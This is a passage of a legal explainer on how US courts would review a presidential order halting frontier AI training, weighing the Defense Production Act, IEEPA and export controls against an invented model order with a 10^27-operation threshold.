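# How US courts would review an executive order halting superintelligence development

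## The order to be judged and the rules courts apply

An executive order is a signed, written instruction from the President to federal departments and agencies. Orders are numbered, appear in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and cite the authority the President relies on, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. An order binds the officials who work under the President, but it binds a private company only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gives the President power over what the company does. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it refused to let President Truman seize the country's steel mills by executive order during the Korean War.

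Congress has not passed a law designed to let a President stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. A President who wanted to do so without new legislation would have to rely on statutes written for other purposes, and the affected companies would ask a court whether those statutes grant that power.

A recent order on a much smaller matter shows the difference between directing federal staff and directing the public. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Presidents may tell their own staff which words to use. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that the order puts no obligation on private parties and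 contains no penalty. But Trump later wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term "mandatory". The free-speech group FIRE, in *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, answered that no President can dictate vocabulary to the public or to companies. FIRE's objection rests on the First Amendment, but the distinction between staff and public also applies to a halt. A President could tell the national laboratories to stop training large models as a matter of ordinary management, but would need a law to tell OpenAI to stop.

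### How a halt would reach a company, and then a judge

A President who wants to control private conduct usually directs an agency to write a rule. A rule is a general regulation for the future, issued under a power that Congress has given the agency. A valid rule binds private people much as a statute does. For most rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice. The act also lets courts set a rule aside if the agency lacked the power to issue it or cannot give a reasoned justification for it.

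When a statute was unclear about an agency's power, courts used to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, called Chevron deference after a 1984 case, in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now look for the best reading themselves. Under the major questions doctrine, the executive also needs clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of vast economic or political significance, as the Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) and again in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023).

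Together these changes make a halt harder to defend if it rests only on old statutes. Before 2024 the government could have argued that a broad word in an old act might reasonably cover AI training. Now it has to persuade a judge that the word does cover it, and if the judge regards the halt as a major question, even a fairly persuasive reading can fail because the text isn't clear enough.

A company that wins its case, or shows early on that it will probably win, can ask for an injunction, a court order that requires someone to do something or stop doing it. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal injunction against a government policy has generally protected only those who sued, so a developer that did not sue could still be bound by the halt.

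### The model order

The following order is invented. It is called the model order from here on.

1. No person may carry out a training run that uses more than 10^27 computing operations.
2. No operator of a cloud service or data centre may supply computing power for such a run.
3. No developer may give a foreign person access to a model that such a run has produced.
4. The Secretary of Commerce shall write the rules that carry out clauses 1 to 3, and may grant exceptions.

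The order lasts 12 months.

Training is the process that sets the billions of internal numbers on which a model's behaviour depends, and an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The model order's threshold is 10^27 operations, a 1 followed by 27 zeros. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, performs 10^20 operations a second and would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach it. Only a well-funded company could attempt a run of that size. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a tenth as high, but it only required developers who crossed the threshold to report to the government, whereas the model order forbids the run.

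The two clauses regulate different kinds of conduct, and the statutes a President might invoke differ in what they cover, so a court could uphold one clause and strike down the other. Clause 1 restricts what a company may do with its own machines and staff, and authority for that is the hardest to find in an old statute. Clause 2 governs a sale of services between two companies. It is also the practical way to enforce the order, since a run of this size takes tens of thousands of chips, and the operator of the building knows who is using them.

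Clause 3 would apply to models that crossed the line before the order took effect and to models trained under one of the Commerce Department's exceptions, since clause 1 already forbids other runs that would produce such models. It is also the clause with the closest real precedent. In June 2026 the US government directed the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could get round the models' safety features. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at the firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, describes what followed. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it cut off every user of both models. On 26 June more than 100 approved US organisations and agencies regained access to Mythos 5, and four days later the government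 lifted the restrictions, though limits on Mythos stayed in place for organisations outside the United States. For two weeks, then, a measure aimed at foreigners worked as a general shutdown. It is a weak precedent for clauses 1 and 2, because it dealt only with access to finished models and named one company.

Clause 4 lets the Commerce Department grant exceptions, so companies will apply for them, and the ban will become a licensing system in which the department decides who may train what. The binding text would also be an agency rule, which can be challenged under the Administrative Procedure Act. The government could cite the 12-month limit in its defence, since a pause sounds milder than a ban. But nothing in the model order stops a President from renewing the pause, and a year is a long time for a company whose competitors abroad keep training.

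### Why the order counts operations

The model order does not use the word "superintelligence" because Executive Order 14434 gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), gives "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the executive order in full. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* sets out the statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. An order halting "super intelligence" as the government now defines it would, on its face, halt spam filters and the software banks use to score loan applications.

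The President could define the term differently in a new order, because Executive Order 14434 allows later presidential action to replace its definition. Federal documents would then define the same term in two ways. A third definition may follow, because the same order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose statutory language for a new federal definition. Arnold & Porter point out that only Congress can change the statutory definition, and that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be made public.

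So a drafter has to define the target some other way, by what a model can do or by how much computing went into it. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tries the first approach. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process that measures the cyber capabilities of AI models, and it lets the Director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". That can work for reviewing models shortly before release, but it suits a halt badly. A company cannot test the capabilities of a model it has not yet trained, so a ban based on capabilities would take effect only after the forbidden model existed. The Cravath lawyers add that developers may have little information about a classified threshold, which makes it hard for them to know whether they have crossed it. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, while most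 people who fear superintelligence have broader concerns.

A count of operations avoids those troubles. The developer can calculate it before the run starts, and a judge can check it without a security clearance. But computing power is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a threshold that catches the most capable models in January may miss some of them by December. Companies would also look for gaps. The Commerce Department's rules would have to settle whether the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning or for generating training data with an older model, and how to treat a developer that runs two stages of 9 × 10^26 operations each and calls them separate projects. A court reviewing the rules would want reasons for each of those choices, and for the 10^27 threshold itself.

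### Federal policy in December 2026

A President who signed the model order today would be reversing the government's declared position. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. An earlier draft reportedly had a window of up to 90 days. Trump withdrew that draft on 21 May over worries that it would slow American companies against Chinese rivals, according to the Arnold & Porter post *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).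 The post also notes that the signed order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

Critics have focused on the order's voluntary nature. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order sets out the framework for a workable regime but does not make it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do not participate.

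Section 3(c) would embarrass the government's lawyers in a case about the model order, but it would not decide the case. It limits only how officials may read one section of Executive Order 14409. That order also contains the usual clause stating that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to hold the President to it. Presidents can also rescind orders as easily as they issue them, as Trump did with Biden's Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office in January 2025. A challenger could still quote the June order as evidence that the same government, looking at the same technology months earlier, thought compulsion unnecessary.

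The second piece of federal policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon run two of the largest cloud businesses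 in the world, so clause 2 of the model order would fall heavily on firms that have not made even the voluntary promises.

On 4 October Trump announced the third piece, a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) names three officials who lead it with him, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members. The Force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. It is meant to coordinate policy, and the announcement gives it no power over companies.

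Members of the Force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December. The companies promised to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). As of that meeting, no reported federal order forbade anyone to train a model.

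### Who wants a halt

The plainest request for a halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Many people in the industry have since warned about the speed of development and about losing control of AI, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports, but such warnings stop short of asking for a ban. Companies that tried to slow down together would risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring mention that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. A binding federal order would at least give the companies an answer to them.

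The President is the most important opponent of a halt. He maintains that nobody can put the brakes on AI, according to iDNES.cz. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms he offered the companies in September as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported the same day in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

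By contrast, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who openly favors stronger rules, reports these figures in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. People who support safety rules also don't necessarily support halting development. Wiblin thinks large majorities in Congress might back narrower measures such as "kill switches", the idea behind the AI Kill Switch Act.

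The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a veto by Trump. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would still need up to 40 more representatives and 11 more senators. Without those votes, a federal halt would have to come by executive order, either from Trump if he changed his mind or from his successor in 2029.

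## Using the Defense Production Act to stop AI training

The Defense Production Act lets the President make private companies fill certain contracts before others. It also lets him control who may receive or use goods, services and buildings. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the armed forces would not have to wait behind civilian customers for steel and machinery. Schadlow notes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that Presidents have since used it in hundreds of ways, some only loosely related to defense. A President who invoked it for the model order would be using a law about production to stop AI training.

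The original Act gave the President more powers than today's does. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, the 1950 law contained seven authorities, and Congress renewed only three titles in 1953. The President lost the powers to requisition property, cap wages and prices, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate loans. The requisition power still existed when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, but the government admitted in *Youngstown* that it had not met the conditions for using it. Today's Act does not let the President take over a data centre. It retains Title I, on priorities and allocations; Title III, on loans and subsidies that expand production; and Title VII, which holds the definitions and several smaller powers.

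### The powers in Title I

Under section 101(a), the President may issue a priority rating, which requires a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defense and perform it ahead of its other business. He may also issue an allocation order, which controls who may receive or use materials, services or facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. That phrase is the government's strongest textual support for halting AI training. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so the President could not use a rating to reassign a developer's researchers.

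Section 101(b) narrows both powers. The President may not use them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs for it cannot otherwise be met without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes these findings as a condition on any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controls on general distribution. The Defense Department routinely puts priority ratings on its contracts without making any finding about the civilian market.

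Title VII defines the things a President may allocate, and the definitions are wide enough for AI.

| Term | Meaning in section 702 | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Raw materials, components, products and items of supply, plus technical information or services ancillary to their use | AI chips and servers |
| Services | Among other things, any effort needed for or incidental to developing, producing or using an industrial resource or critical technology item | Cloud computing |
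| Facilities | Buildings and other improvements to land, except farms, places of worship and private homes, plus services relating to their use | Data centres |

"National defense" is the harder term to satisfy. The definition that the Congressional Research Service quotes covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. Congress later added emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Losing control of an AI system is not on the list. Section 702 explains "homeland security" by reference to terrorism, so the government would do better to rely on critical infrastructure, which means physical or computer systems so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. A finding that models above the threshold could disable power grids would fit that definition,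 but it would be harder to fit a finding that superintelligence might end human control over the future, even though such a system would presumably endanger power grids too.

The penalties are light for companies of this size. A person who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law can raise the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, or to twice what the company gained from the offense. Executives would probably worry more about the prison term. Section 706 also lets the government ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court would risk contempt fines that grow until it obeys.

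Under Section 707, a cloud company that cut off a developer to comply with an allocation order would owe no damages, even if a court later struck the order down. Cloud companies would therefore have little reason to take legal risks for a customer, which would make clause 2 easier to enforce than clause 1.

### In force, but only until 11 December 2026

Title I and most of the rest of the Act expire unless Congress renews them, which it has lately done for months at a time. These provisions lapsed at the end of September 2025. In November 2025 Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense authorization act then extended them to 30 September 2026.

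Trump signed the latest extension, part of a stopgap spending law, on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The bill text changes the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (The Trucker, 2026) lists defense production among the authorities the signed law extended.

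As of 3 December, Congress had not settled what would follow the 11 December funding deadline, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The White House had suggested a stopgap through 31 March, while the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee preferred February, according to CBS News's *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A new spending law would extend the Defense Production Act only if it named the Act and changed the expiry date, as Congress did in September. The powers behind clauses 1 and 2 were in force in early December 2026 but were due to expire about a week later.

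Section 707, which protects companies that comply, and section 708, on voluntary agreements, would stay in force after a lapse. The law firm Haynes Boone advises that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but companies must still carry out existing ones. An allocation order is less secure, because the clause that preserves old obligations covers contracts, guarantees, commitments and similar undertakings, and a developer would argue that a command it never agreed to is none of these. If a court accepted that argument, a lapse of Title I during the model order's 12 months would end the halt without Congress having to vote against it.

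Congress could also renew the Act on tighter terms. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend most of the Act to September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the President use Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A President determined to halt AI training could declare a national emergency first, but challengers could then attack that declaration too. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) would instead move the Act's expiration date to 2031 without changing its powers, which would be much better for a President planning a halt.

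### Writing clauses 1 and 2 as allocation orders

The model order tells the Secretary of Commerce to write the rules, which fits how the Act is already administered. Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, delegates the President's Title I powers among several departments, and Commerce holds them for most industrial goods and services, including chips. Commerce's regulations, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, already describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for future defense orders. A directive makes a company take or refrain from a specified action. An allotment caps the quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific use.

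Before Commerce could act, another department would have to determine in writing that the allocation supports a program necessary for national defense. The Secretary of Defense would make that determination if the program were the military's own need for computing power, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would make it if the program were the protection of critical infrastructure. The choice of program matters because a court would later compare the order with it.

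Commerce could then turn the two clauses into these invented orders:

1. No person may use AI chips, a data centre or a cloud service to carry out a training run of more than 10^27 operations. (A directive, for clause 1.)
2. No operator of a data centre or cloud service may supply any customer with more than 10^27 operations for a single training run. (An allotment, for clause 2.)

The allotment is the more natural use of the Act, because computing power is a service that one company sells to another, 10^27 operations is a quantity of it, and a training run is a specific use. The directive reaches a developer that owns its chips and building and buys no computing power, but the government would have to argue that "allocate" covers telling a company what to do with equipment it already has. The word "facilities" supports that argument a little, because an owner can put a building to different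 uses and an order can choose among them.

Section 101(b) requires the President to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a "material". The government would argue that the allotment needs no findings because cloud computing is a service and a data centre is a facility, and that the directive needs none because it regulates how developers use chips, not how chips are distributed. A challenger would answer that "materials" includes services ancillary to the use of a product, and that a cloud company sells the use of its chips. A careful President would make the findings anyway. Trump made them for protective equipment and ventilators in Executive Order 13909 in March 2020.

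The first finding looks easy enough to support, since the government could show that advanced AI chips are scarce and that the military wants them. The second is harder because it concerns whether defense needs for the chips can be met, and the model order doesn't send any chips to the military. A developer could obey the order by running many projects of 9 × 10^26 operations, or by using every chip to answer customers' questions, so after a year the Defense Department might have no more computing power than it had at the start.

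Commerce could fix the mismatch by adding a real set-aside, but that would only delay training. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example needs about 116 days to reach 10^27 operations. If Commerce reserved 30% of it for defense work, the remaining chips would take about 165 days. To push the finish past the model order's 12 months, Commerce would have to reserve about 68% of the cluster, and the developer could respond by renting more chips elsewhere. Priority ratings have a similar weakness, and the government would also have to pay for what it orders. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting the cluster for a year would cost about $1.75 billion.

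### Whether a power to allocate can stop an activity

The government's best precedents come from the Second World War. On 8 October 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the industrial side of the war effort, issued Limitation Order L-208, closing the country's nonessential gold mines to free equipment and miners for producing copper and other metals needed for the war. Starting a week later, the order barred operators from using any material, facility or equipment to break new ore. Clause 1 could copy this wording almost exactly, barring the use of any material, facility or equipment for a training run.

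L-208 rested on the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which predates the Defense Production Act. The 1942 act let the President allocate materials and facilities once he was satisfied that defense requirements would cause a shortage, so the Board's order began by declaring a shortage of the critical materials that gold mines used. When the owners sued for compensation, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the closure was a regulation and had not taken their property. Because the dispute was over compensation, the case is weak authority on how far a power to allocate extends. It would matter more if a developer sought compensation for a halted training run.

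*L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944) is a closer precedent. Officials barred a fuel oil dealer from receiving oil for resale for a year after finding that it had broken wartime rationing rules. The Court upheld the ban under the allocation power of the 1942 Act, reasoning that a dealer who diverts scarce oil is a poor channel for distributing it. The Court added that removing a dealer for reasons unrelated to the distribution of fuel oil would be a quite different case. A developer challenging the model order would quote that passage, because the order halts training over what the trained model might do, which is unrelated to the distribution of chips.

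When Congress wrote the Defense Production Act in 1950, it reused the 1942 language about allocating "in such manner, upon such conditions" as the President thinks necessary, but left out the explicit requirement of a shortage. The government would argue that Congress knew how the War Production Board had used those words and chose to repeat them with fewer conditions. Practice during the Korean War supports that argument. From mid-1951, the Commerce Department's National Production Authority ran the Controlled Materials Plan, which divided steel, copper and aluminum among military and civilian programs every quarter. A manufacturer could buy only its allotment. Later that year, the agency issued Order M-90, which banned the manufacture of color television sets. Its stated aim was to conserve scarce materials, but officials also wanted electronics engineers for military work.

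Order M-90, the television ban, is the closest the Act has come to halting a particular technology, but it is weaker precedent than it looks. CBS, the company with the most at stake, had already agreed to suspend production at the mobilization director's request, so nobody seriously tested the order. Both the ban and the Controlled Materials Plan also began before Congress restricted section 101 by adding section 101(b) in 1953. The Korean War orders therefore show what a President could do under section 101 before that restriction.

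A more recent order did have to satisfy section 101(b). In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting masks, gloves and other protective equipment without its approval, because it wanted the masks for American hospitals. An allocation order can therefore be a prohibition, even under the current Act.

| Measure | Statute | What it stopped | What the government wanted to free |
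|---|---|---|---|
| Order L-208 (1942) | Second War Powers Act | Work at nonessential gold mines | Mining equipment and miners |
| Controlled Materials Plan (1951) | Defense Production Act, before section 101(b) | Purchases of metal above an allotment | Steel, copper and aluminum |
| Order M-90 (1951) | Defense Production Act, before section 101(b) | Manufacture of color television sets | Scarce materials and engineers |
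| Export rule for protective equipment (2020) | Defense Production Act, with section 101(b) | Unapproved exports | Masks and gloves for US hospitals |

In each case, the government stopped one use of a resource to free it for another. The model order is not meant to free anything for another use. The dispute over the Act centers on this difference, and the textual arguments are mostly about whether "allocate" requires a competing use.

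Government lawyers would argue that section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act lets the President deny computing power to a dangerous training run. The section allows him to allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. They would say that denying computing power to a run that endangers this infrastructure protects it. Section 101(a) does not mention a shortage. Commerce's regulations give the government some support, since they list an order to stop or reduce production of an item as an example of a directive.

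The challenger would first reply that to allocate ordinarily means to divide something up, and that a rule barring one use without addressing the others doesn't divide anything. The Act's purpose also supports the challenger. Its opening sections concern an industrial base able to supply what national defense requires, and every remaining title serves that end. Commerce's regulations also restrict allocation to cases where priority ratings cannot meet defense needs, or where relying on them would severely disrupt the civilian economy. Commerce could rewrite those regulations quickly, since the Act exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act's procedures. But if it changed them in order to issue the halt, it would be conceding that the halt did not fit the old ones.

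Modern practice also favors the challenger. In 2026 the administration has used the Act to increase supply. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) covers an effort to raise gasoline and diesel output. Even in the Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, officials threatened to use the Act to obtain an AI model on their own terms. The DPA Modernization Act would add a subcommittee to study how artificial intelligence affects national defense and how it could improve efficiency and encourage innovation, but would not give the subcommittee any power to restrict AI.

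However, a challenger would have trouble relying on the Act's critics, because they describe how broadly it can be used. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. The law professor Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, observes that the Act seems to allow fairly heavy-handed control of the economy. If Presidents may call gas pipelines and renewable energy national defense, it is hard to see why protection against dangerous AI should fall outside the term.

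But these are mostly examples of spending, which seldom produces a plaintiff. In 2025 the Defense Department bought $400 million of stock in the mining company MP Materials under section 303. The Congressional Research Service points out that the section does not explicitly mention buying shares, but the company had no reason to object. A halt would impose large losses on developers that can afford lawyers, so a court would have to decide questions about the Act that no one had to litigate during years of subsidies. The government has a respectable case under clause 2 if Commerce ties the halt to a documented defense need for the same computing power. Its case for a bare prohibition under clause 1 is poor.

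### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden has already used the Act on AI developers. His Executive Order 14110 relied on section 705, which lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from anyone, as far as this is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, their security against theft, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, the speed of the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

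In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the executive order four months later.

Opponents attacked the legal basis from the start, including at a House subcommittee hearing in March 2024 titled *White House Overreach on AI*. They argued that section 705 exists to support the Act's other powers, and that the government was not rating contracts for AI models, or allocating or subsidizing them. Without such a program, they said, the reports were really safety regulation. They also objected that Biden had used a wartime law without a war or a comparable emergency.

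Commerce answered that the armed forces would depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether American industry could supply them and whether they were safe and reliable. The department has used section 705 to survey defense suppliers for decades. In November 2026, the Defense and Commerce departments announced another survey, covering about 500 manufacturers and the barriers to 3D printing. Newsroom America files that survey under the Act. Biden's order differed from these surveys mainly by requiring ongoing reports and covering dangers as well as capacity. No court ruled on the order before Trump revoked it.

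Biden's reporting requirement offers modest support for a halt. Even if his lawyers were right, they had shown only that the President may demand information, and a developer that files a report can go on training. Section 705 would be useful mainly for enforcing clauses 1 and 2, because Commerce could require cloud companies to identify customers using tens of thousands of chips at once. That use would be easier to defend than Biden's, since the reports would help Commerce administer an actual allocation order. If a court struck down the allocation order, the government would have to defend the reports on Biden's theory.

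The fine for refusing to provide information is also $10,000, and the DPA Modernization Act would raise it to $100,000. Section 705 makes most of the information confidential, which might persuade some developers to answer without contesting the request.

### A pause that the companies accept

Alternatively, the companies could agree to stop, and the government could protect them from antitrust law under section 708. Without that protection, developers that slowed down together would risk more antitrust suits like those already filed. With it, a company can defend itself against an antitrust claim by showing that it acted to carry out an approved agreement and followed its terms.

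Before companies can negotiate an agreement, the President or a delegated official must find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The official then consults the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and invites companies to negotiate. A federal official chairs the negotiations, which are fully transcribed. Once the companies have a text, the sponsoring official must certify that it is necessary. The Attorney General must find, and publish the finding, that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement lasts for up to five years unless the government renews it.

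Trump used this section in June 2026, when he found that bottlenecks in the munitions industry threatened national defense and delegated the power to make agreements to the Defense Secretary (Edwards 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*). This was meant to let weapons makers work together in ways that might otherwise count as anticompetitive, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. The Pentagon official in charge had been working toward such an agreement since about September 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Reaching the finding therefore took roughly nine months, even though weapons makers and the Pentagon shared the goal. A pause on frontier training would have to take effect faster than that to be of much use.

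Under a section 708 pause, each developer might agree not to start a training run above 10^27 operations until an outside auditor had tested its safety controls. The companies might also have to tell one another and the government about planned runs. The agreement could not cover prices or customers, because the Attorney General must look for the least anticompetitive version. The controls and auditors promised in the White House Accord would provide some of what the pause needs, but the Accord itself does not protect its signers from antitrust suits.

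An opponent would have a serious argument that holding back AI does not "help provide for the national defense", since agreements under the section have usually helped companies supply more, as with munitions. The government would have to argue that the pause protects critical infrastructure, much as it would for an allocation order. With an agreement, though, the companies would be on the government's side, and the likely plaintiff would be a customer or rival claiming antitrust damages.

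The other, practical objection is that an agreement binds only those who join it. Microsoft and Amazon did not even sign the Accord, foreign developers have no reason to take part, and a signer that saw a competitor pulling ahead could withdraw. A President might try to keep everyone in by threatening allocation orders, but the more he did so, the more easily a company could later claim that it had not consented voluntarily.

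Section 708, unlike Title I, has no expiry date. If Congress let the rest of the Act lapse on 11 December 2026, companies could still sign a pause agreement the next day. However, the lapse would suspend the section 702 definition of "national defense", so the lawyers drafting the agreement would need to define the term themselves.

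## Using emergency economic powers and export controls

The government's main difficulty under the Defense Production Act is that the power to "allocate" is an awkward basis for a ban. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is better worded for this purpose, because it lets the President "prevent or prohibit" economic dealings during an emergency. Most American sanctions rest on it, but its use is limited by whose property is involved and where the threat comes from. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers less conduct, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to make Anthropic withdraw two finished models. That is the closest the US government has come to halting a developer's work.

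### What IEEPA requires

To use IEEPA, a President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source wholly or substantially outside the United States, and then declare a national emergency over it. He may then act through instructions, licences or other means, so he could run the model order's exceptions as a licensing system.

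IEEPA lets the President investigate, block (while an investigation lasts), regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit a long list of dealings in property, including its use, transfer, import and export. But it must be "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". This foreign-interest requirement is the main obstacle to using IEEPA against an American developer.

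Declaring the emergency is the easiest step. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, the oldest declared during the Iranian hostage crisis. Congress can end one only by passing a law, which the President can veto. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and the model order also lasts 12 months.

It is harder to show that the threat comes from abroad. If the fear is that people lose control of a superintelligent system, that system would most likely come from a laboratory in California. A President would have to describe the danger differently, perhaps as Chinese spies stealing a model or a hostile army using one for cyberattacks. That description would limit what he could do, because IEEPA lets him use its powers only to deal with the threat he declared. If the threat is theft, a judge could reasonably ask why the order stops training instead of protecting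 the trained models.

The Berman Amendment also bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Two federal courts relied on this exemption in 2020, in *TikTok v. Trump* and *Marland v. Trump*, when they blocked Commerce Department rules against the video app TikTok. The rules targeted the app's business partners, such as app stores and hosting companies, but the judges found that the restrictions would still indirectly restrict the videos. A chatbot's answers are mostly text, so a developer would make the same argument against clause 3 of the model order, which denies foreign persons access to covered models.

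Anyone who willfully violates an IEEPA order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Defense Production Act's maximum prison term is one year.

### What the tariff case left of the nine verbs

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs, relying on the power to "regulate" importation. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Six justices joined Part II-B of the opinion, which deals with the ordinary meaning of the statute's verbs, and three of them also relied on the major questions doctrine.

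Chief Justice Roberts began by noting that IEEPA's list of powers doesn't mention tariffs or duties, which Congress has named in the statutes that do delegate the tariff power. "Regulate" is a broad word, he wrote, but the government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot tax the trading of securities. The government's reading would also have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because the same verbs cover exports and the Constitution forbids taxing exports.

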